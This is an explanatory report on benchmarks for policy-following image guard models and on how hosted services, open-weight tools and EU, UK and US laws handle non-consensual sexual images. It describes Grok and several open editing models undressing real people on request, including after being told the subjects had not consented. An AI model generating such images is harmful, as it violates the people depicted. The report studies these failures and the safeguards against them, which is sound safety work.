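Song and colleagues published PolicyShiftBench and PolicyShiftGuard in July 2026. PolicyShiftBench tests whether guard models follow the policy they are given. It has 265 pictures and 2,000 cases, each pairing one picture with a set of seven policies.

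### One picture, several policies

The test uses 28 policies for different services, including social media, medical education, journalism, gaming and online pharmacies. The journalism policy allows real violence in news and historical records but blocks violence from films and games. The gaming policy allows fictional violence and blocks real violence. A guard should therefore allow a news photograph of a massacre under the journalism policy and block it under the gaming policy.

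The researchers derived the correct verdicts from the three labelling models' majority answers and the code for each policy. Half of the 2,000 cases are violations. For 1,000 cases, the researchers used 16 policies from PolicyShiftGuard's training but different pictures. For the other 1,000, they used 12 new policies, including the ones for medical education and journalism.

### Scoring pairs of verdicts

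The Policy Shift Score is the score for getting both verdicts right that Song and colleagues used in their training experiments. To calculate it, they first group the cases that share a picture x and a target category c, such as nudity. Within each group, they find every pair of cases with different correct verdicts. The group's score is

s(x, c) = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs with different correct verdicts)

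The Policy Shift Score is the average of s(x, c) over all groups that contain at least one such pair, expressed as a percentage. Averaging over groups keeps pictures that appear with many policies from dominating the score.

Suppose a picture appears under two policies that block it and two that allow it. Pairing each blocking policy with each allowing policy gives four pairs. A model that judges both blocking cases but only one allowing case correctly has an accuracy of 75%. It gets both verdicts right in only two of the four pairs, so the group scores 50%.

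A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, because it gets one case in every pair wrong. Tossing a coin for each case would score 25 on average. A score well below 25 means the model usually gives the same verdict under both policies.

The score counts only whether the model blocks or allows the picture. If a privacy policy prohibits a picture and the model blocks it because of nudity, the model still gets credit.

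### Results on PolicyShiftBench

The table shows selected results, averaged over the familiar and new policies. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
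| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 73.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

Apart from PolicyShiftGuard, the specialised guards were about as accurate as random guessing. The best general-purpose models did much better, despite having no specific training as guards. Size also helped, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had a shift score of 27.4, compared with 4.8 for the 7-billion version.

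The test format may have put some guards at a disadvantage. ShieldGemma 2, for example, normally checks a picture against one policy at a time, while each prompt here contained seven. An operator might get better results by running it once for each policy.

F1 is a poor measure of policy following. On a test where half the cases are violations, a program that blocks everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is

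2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

On the familiar policies, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9 and an accuracy of 50.0%, which together imply that it blocked about 97% of the cases. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 (57.8) but a higher accuracy (66.6%) and a higher shift score (42.7, compared with 2.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B). An operator choosing between them by F1 would therefore pick Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even though it blocks almost everything.

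Llama Guard 4 had the opposite problem. It rarely blocked a picture under any policy, so its shift score was also close to zero. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it blocked only about 18% of the cases with familiar policies and 5% of those with new ones.

### Unfamiliar policies

An operator's policy will usually be new to the guard model. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on familiar policies to 69.9% on new ones, while Gemini's rose from 70.1% to 78.3%. But PolicyShiftGuard's shift score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4, well above Gemini's 55.9 on the new policies.

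These results seem inconsistent, because it should be harder to get both verdicts in a pair right than to get a single case right. One unusual policy, written for a service that checks customers' identities, explains most of the discrepancy. It allows only pictures of identity documents or bank cards, so even selfies and landscapes are blocked. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in 15.3% of the 150 cases that tested this policy, and Gemini in 92.0%. Without those cases, PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy on new policies would be about 79.5% and Gemini's about 75.9%.

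The training policies are a more likely cause than unclear wording, because the new policy explicitly states that a picture without an identity document or bank card is a violation. Every privacy policy that Song and colleagues list for training blocks identity documents, so the new policy reverses what the guard had learned.

The shift score probably leaves this failure out, because it counts only pairs of cases with different correct verdicts. Only one new policy concerns privacy, and the correct verdict for nearly all of its cases is "block". We can tell this from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that almost never blocked anything and got only 1.3% of these cases right.

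The next table shows accuracy for each category of new policy. Llama Guard 4 is a useful comparison because it allowed nearly everything.

| New policies | Cases | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | PolicyShiftGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity: medical education | 66 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 95.5 |
| Violence: journalism, gaming | 169 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 76.9 |
| Regulated goods: regions with legal cannabis, pharmacies | 113 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 72.6 |
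| Brands and copyright: creative tools, brand protection | 169 | 45.6 | 69.2 | 56.2 | 80.5 |
| Culture: halal and kosher, Japanese etiquette, Hindu customs | 255 | 47.1 | 71.0 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Privacy: identity documents only | 150 | 4.7 | 51.3 | 92.0 | 15.3 |
| Text in images: anti-spam | 78 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 90.9 | 75.6 |

PolicyShiftGuard scored 95.5% under the medical policy, but this is weak evidence that it can apply a medical exception. Llama Guard 4 scored 90.9% while blocking very little, so most of the 66 pictures must have been acceptable, and a program that allowed every picture would have done almost as well. A hospital would need to test the guard on nude pictures that its policy blocks as well as on clinical ones.

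Most of the pictures of regulated goods were also acceptable under the new policies. PolicyShiftGuard did much worse than Llama Guard 4 in this category, so it must have blocked many pictures that it should have allowed. One of the new policies treats cannabis and tobacco as legal goods, and the other lets pharmacies display such products as long as nobody is consuming them. All the training policies in this category blocked cannabis. As with identity documents, the guard did badly when a new policy allowed something that every training policy had prohibited.

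PolicyShiftGuard scored 76.9% on violence, higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 76.3% without any guard training. The researchers report only overall shift scores. Scores for each category would show whether the guard's verdicts change correctly between the journalism and gaming policies. Without them, a newspaper can't tell how reliably the guard would apply an exception for news.

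### Edited pictures

Piao and colleagues vary both the picture and the policy in SafeEditBench, the test they used in their fine-tuning experiments. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and had Google's image editor Nano Banana change only the unsafe part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so a guard model has to notice the edited detail to tell them apart.

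Gemini wrote the five policies, and people then labelled the 62 pairs under each one. L5, the strictest, is a religious policy that prohibits even a kiss. The table gives accuracy for L1, which has no violations to detect, and F1 for the other policies, all as percentages.

| Model | L1 (accuracy) | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
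| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

GLM-4V-9B, a general vision-language model, blocked every picture under L1, although all of them were acceptable under that policy. It also had the highest F1 of the 11 models compared under L5. But about 59% of the pictures violate L5, so a program that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 74, higher than any of the models' scores. Llama Guard got a perfect score under L1 and zero under three of the other four policies, as a model that rarely blocks anything would.

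Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well under the more conventional policies, L3 and L4, and badly under the extreme ones. Their results don't clearly support this, since nine of the 11 models had a higher F1 under L5 than under L3. Stricter policies have more violations, which tends to raise F1 even if the model's verdicts stay the same. The researchers could avoid this problem by scoring pairs, as PolicyShiftBench does.

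The best SafeGuard-VL version scored less than one point higher overall than the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and with so few pictures, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who has checked the results?

The guards have had mixed results on other teams' benchmarks. The version of SafeGuard-VL that Song and colleagues tested on PolicyShiftBench was barely more accurate than guessing. They also report that PolicyShiftGuard-7B averaged 61.7 on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is the best evidence that PolicyShiftGuard can follow policies written in a different style, because another team supplied the policies and people labelled the pictures.

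That test is still not an independent replication. PolicyShiftGuard's own developers ran it, and their scores for four other models match those Piao and colleagues had already published, so the developers probably copied them. Both teams also include researchers from Fudan University.

A third test, in *SingGuard*, has 2,000 examples with changing rules. The SingGuard model is 74.2% accurate on it, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Some of the rule changes don't change the correct verdict, so a model that ignores the new rule can still be right in those cases.

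In all three studies, the team that built the test also built the guard that did best on it. No outside team appears to have repeated PolicyShiftBench or SafeEditBench. Even if the teams reported everything honestly, they knew their test's format and style of policy when they designed their guard's training.

PolicyShiftGuard may have had an advantage on its own test, because the same procedure produced the labels for both training and testing. If the labelling models regularly mislabelled a type of picture as medical, the guard could learn that mistake and be marked correct for repeating it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were not trained on these labels.

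The code for the new policies also uses the same list of facts about pictures as the old code, such as whether someone is wearing swimwear or drinking alcohol, but combines them differently. So the test doesn't measure how well a guard applies a rule that depends on a fact outside this list.

Another limitation is that the 1,000 cases with new policies contain only 152 different pictures, so a model that misreads one picture may get several cases wrong. The 95% margin of error for PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy of 69.9% would be about 3 percentage points if all the cases were independent, and about 7 points in the extreme case where the model gets either all or none of a picture's cases right.

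Some of the published scores for other models also can't have been calculated from the full test. Qwen3.5-2B has a reported accuracy of 66.4% and an F1 of 18.2 on the familiar policies. With 500 violations and 500 acceptable cases, that accuracy would require catching at least 164 violations, which would give an F1 of at least 49. The researchers may have left out answers that their software could not read. The scores for the models in the first table don't have this inconsistency.

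Human reviewers partly checked the labels. Given only the picture and the policies, they chose the correct verdict 88% of the time for familiar policies and 90% for new ones. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was close to human accuracy on familiar policies but about 20 points below it on new ones. When reviewers also saw the official answer, they considered 95% of the cases reasonable. This supports the labels, but the review was internal, and seeing the answer may have made reviewers more likely to accept it.

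### Vague and contradictory policies

PolicyShiftBench's gaming policy contradicts itself, as its social media policy on nudity does. It lists real violence without a fictional setting as blocked, but news and historical records as allowed. The news photograph of a massacre fits both descriptions, and the code blocks it.

The family-friendly policy on regulated goods has a similar conflict. It prohibits cannabis but allows "substances in laboratory/educational settings", so a cannabis leaf in a laboratory fits both lists. The code blocks this too. Some of the errors the test records may therefore be disagreements about how to interpret the policy's wording.

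Other policies prevent the conflict by stating which rule takes priority. For example, the strict family policy on nudity states that an artistic or medical context does not override its bans. An operator could easily add a sentence like this, but neither PolicyShiftBench nor SafeEditBench compares the same policy with and without one, so we don't know how much it would help. *SingGuard*'s training data included changes to rule priority, which might make its guard better at following such sentences.

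Vague policies cause a different problem, because people may disagree about the right verdict. SafeEditBench's L4 prohibits pictures that focus on decay, excess or purposelessness unless they have a clear artistic, educational or socially useful message. One annotator might decide that a photograph of an abandoned factory violates this rule because it shows decay, while another might allow it as art. If a guard disagrees with the official label, the guard may have failed or the rule may have no clear answer. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how often people agree under each policy.

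Text inside a picture can also sway a guard's verdict, because a vision-language model reads those words along with the policy.

A guard may give consistent answers even when its policy is unclear, which could mislead an operator into thinking the policy is clear. PolicyShiftGuard had the same scores in all three runs of PolicyShiftBench, including on policies it often applied wrongly. To check whether a policy is clear, an operator can have two people apply it separately to a few dozen borderline pictures, then rewrite any rule on which they disagree. The operator can then test the guard on the pictures they agree on, including some that the old policy allowed and the new one blocks, and some that the old policy blocked and the new one allows.

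## What do deployed services and laws now demand of filters?

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs of clothed people to show them in bikinis, in underwear or in sexual poses. A picture of someone in a bikini contains no nudity, so even a perfect nudity filter would allow it. Legislators have since begun to define such harm by who is in the picture and whether they agreed to it, and most filters were not built to check either.

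### The Grok episode

Users needed only a photograph and a few words to make sexualised images with Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate that Grok made about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed tens of thousands of Grok's images and found that more than half showed adults or children with their clothes digitally removed, according to The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026).

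In January, X blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and limited image generation to paying subscribers. In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing. The subscription requirement makes abusers easier to identify but doesn't stop them.

Reuters found that Grok continued to sexualise people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Filters often lack information about consent, but in these tests the prompts included it.

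Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue. In October, Ofcom reported that it had gathered evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X responded to reports. This evidence concerns X's duties as a platform more than the quality of Grok's image filter. Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional view.

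By then, Grok's developer (formerly xAI, now SpaceXAI) had also stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornography. A filter can enforce this rule more easily than a ban on non-consensual images, because the rule depends mainly on what the picture shows. But the rule also blocks consensual material and doesn't address bikini edits.

The European Commission was also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated that investigation as open on 3 December.

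### Checking who is in the picture

A service that edits photographs has both the original and the result. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose comparing them. Their method has two checks:

1. A face-recognition model measures how similar the faces in the two pictures are.
2. A nudity detector or a CLIP-based classifier scores the result for sexual content.

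The method flags only edits that preserve the face and produce a sexual image, so an explicit picture of an invented person should pass.

A filter that requires both conditions produces fewer false positives but can miss more violations. Amazon Rekognition caught 70.7% of the sexual pictures in the CERTH study. If a face check recognised 95% of preserved faces and the two checks' errors were independent, together they would catch about 67% of violations (0.707 × 0.95).

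Bouchaud and Faddoul also acknowledge that the threshold for face similarity is arbitrary, that the method can't detect a fake of a celebrity if the user uploads no photograph, and that it can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed. Because of this last gap, the method doesn't fully solve the problem that Grok exposed.

A service could also measure how much more of the body an edited image shows than the original. This would catch an edit that replaced a coat with a bikini, but it would also flag the same edit in a clothes shop's virtual fitting room. The two edits may differ only in whether the person agreed, which the image doesn't show, so the shop would need to record its customers' consent separately.

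### What hosted services check

OpenAI's system for ChatGPT Images 2.5 inspects uploaded photographs as well as prompts and results, so it has the pictures needed to compare an upload with the result. The celebrity category in Google's filter for Imagen does not protect a private person whose former partner uploads a photograph of them.

Live video allows less time for checks. An ordinary generator can hold back a finished picture until the output filter has approved it, but a real-time video generator shows each part as it makes it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that the video company Runway has built for its coming real-time models:

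1. Runway checks the prompt and any uploaded picture or video before generation starts.
2. While the user watches, the system sends frames to a moderation model and stops the stream if the model finds a violation.
3. Before the user can download or share the video, Runway checks all of it, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be a problem in context.

The second step uses Zentropi's CoPE-B, a small trained addition to Google's Gemma 4. The combined model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so it is about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than 0.5 seconds on average.

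The viewer may see prohibited material for longer than that. If the system sends a frame for review every t seconds and each review takes r seconds, the exposure can last up to t + r seconds. If it sends a frame every 0.5 seconds and each review takes 0.4 seconds, the exposure could last 0.9 seconds, or about 22 frames of video at 24 frames per second. McDowell gives the exposure as less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another, but does not state how often the system samples frames or how long the slowest reviews take.

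In Runway's own tests, the input check blocked most of the worst content. Borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as a woman's nipples, before the stream stopped. Runway published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the system misses violations or interrupts acceptable videos. A glimpse like this probably does little harm if the person is invented, but an undressed picture of a real person is more serious, so checking uploaded photographs at the start matters more.

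McDowell also doesn't say whether CoPE-B reads a written policy. Zentropi designed an earlier model, CoPE-A, to label text according to a policy supplied along with the text, so CoPE-B may well do the same for images. Even if it does, Runway might give it one policy for all customers. Runway could then change its rules quickly, but a film studio and a school would still have the same filter.

### Open-weight models

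People who run a downloaded model, such as FLUX.2-dev or Stable Diffusion XL, decide whether to filter its output, whatever its licence requires.

Many people use such models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and "Spaces", small apps that run them in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether these Spaces had safeguards, what their models could do and what people asked for.

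Researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task in June 2026 and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Those that did check output typically used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which covers 17 concepts, none of which concern identity or consent. The language model may have misread some code or missed filters on outside services that a Space relied on.

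The researchers then tested the models behind the nine top-ranked Spaces for image editing. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model, in plain words, to undress them. Seven of the nine complied. A test of one request on nine models can't show how often open models comply in general, but it shows that users of these popular models needed no special skill.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual submissions, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, which is about 61% of all submissions. About 95% of the targets were women. Only 3.6% of the submissions concerned recognisable people, so a celebrity filter would have protected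 very few of the targets.

It is doubtful that 73% is a minimum for such Spaces, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. People who got an error message may have tried again in different words, and if those with sexual requests did this more often, they would be overrepresented. People whom other services had refused may also have gone looking for an unfiltered tool.

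Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. According to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked the company to specify the technical obstacles and explain the roles of the model's developer, the Space's operator and Hugging Face in preventing misuse.

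Bouchaud and Faddoul responded to the argument that Hugging Face Spaces contain too many kinds of code to moderate. They found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a common framework that usually lets software send requests to an app automatically. They built a system to test whether a Space will undress a person in an image, and found several that did. This doesn't prove that Hugging Face could inspect every user's request, but the company wouldn't need to do that to find the worst Spaces and remove them or require a filter.

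### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition to the AI Act. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material.

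The table compares this prohibition with a nudity detector that makes no mistakes. The person shown has not consented unless the table states otherwise.

| Picture | Nudity detector | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a colleague, edited to show her in a bikini | Passes | Not covered |
| The same photograph, edited to show her topless | Flags | Covered |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | Flags | Not covered |
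| Cartoon of a naked politician | Flags | Not covered |
| Medical simulation of a patient's body, with consent | Flags | Not covered |
| Existing intimate photograph with a new background | Flags | Not covered |

The detector and the prohibition agree only in the first two rows. In the first row, both allow the kind of edit that caused much of the outcry over Grok. The prohibition's explanatory text excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, but other laws, such as those on harassment or data protection, may still apply to a bikini edit.

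The last row reflects an exception for changes that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the sexual activity shown. A filter therefore needs the original picture to apply the rule correctly. Sharing the photograph may still be a crime under other laws.

The explanatory text also gives examples from art and medicine. The prohibition generally doesn't cover non-realistic artistic nudes, and in exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors may generate intimate images of a patient who can't consent. The text gives no example for news, but ordinary news photographs aren't affected because they aren't AI-generated. A newspaper would need an identifiable victim's consent to generate a realistic AI reconstruction showing their intimate parts.

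### Duties on generators

The EU prohibition applies to a company that puts an image generator on the market if the system is meant to make the prohibited images. It also applies if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

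The explanatory text lists filters among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The Regulation sets no maximum error rate, so a regulator would have to judge whether success rates like those White Circle reported for its attacks are low enough. The safeguards of a Space that relied only on Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker would be harder to defend.

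According to the explanatory text, the way a developer distributes an open-weight model affects which corrections are reasonable. The developer can't recall every downloaded copy but can improve the next version. It may be harder to decide who is responsible for a Hugging Face Space, because different people may have trained the model, built the app and provided the server.

Organisations that use an AI system break the rule only if they use it to make the prohibited images, so an accidental nude is not a violation on their part. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, which leaves criminal law to deal with many individual abusers. Bouchaud and Semenzin point to a 2024 EU directive that requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing certain sexual deepfakes.

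Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, had asked legislators to impose liability only for systems that lack adequate safeguards and to avoid overregulating open-source development. The final text largely follows this. They also wanted to mandate a request for consent before a system depicts a real person, but under the Regulation's explanatory text, only systems intended to make intimate images are expected to have a way to collect and prove consent.

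### Duties on platforms and publishers

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers publishing images rather than generating them. Under certain conditions, it is a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI fake. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act has exceptions for legitimate medical, scientific and educational purposes, and the offence involving adults excludes matters of public concern, which leaves some room for news reporting. A company that runs a generator but gives users nowhere to publish has no removal duty under the Act.

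In January 2026 the US Senate also passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue the people who made such images, but the bill still needed House approval.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, and the Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

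Platforms can compare uploads with images that victims have already reported, which a generator's output filter can't do for a new image. But by the time a victim reports an image, other people have usually seen it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued for the new prohibition by saying that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect people from undressing tools, which users may find through app stores, search engines and social networks. Such requests do not mean that a company has broken the law.

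### Who should write the policy?

A government can set minimum protections for people who have no contract with the service. The woman in an uploaded photograph didn't choose the generator or accept its terms, so neither the developer nor the user can waive her rights. But a government that wrote the whole policy could use it to suppress criticism, especially if the list of banned content were secret. A narrow rule about intimate images of identifiable people is harder to misuse this way than a broad ban on "harmful" pictures.

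The developer knows what the model can produce and can build in safeguards that every customer receives. Hardly any of the Hugging Face Spaces in the audit had added a check, which suggests that safeguards may be missing when they are left to the people who build on a model. A default filter would protect people even if an app's builder never thought about moderation.

The developer can keep the ban on undressing people without their consent while letting operators change other rules, such as those on clinical nudity, because operators know their own contexts better than the developer does. The guard's policy would have to state that this ban takes priority.

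Users can reasonably make their own filter stricter, for example to avoid gore. They can also consent to pictures of themselves, if the service can reliably check who they are. A checkbox stating that the person in a photograph has agreed is no more reliable than a user's stated purpose.
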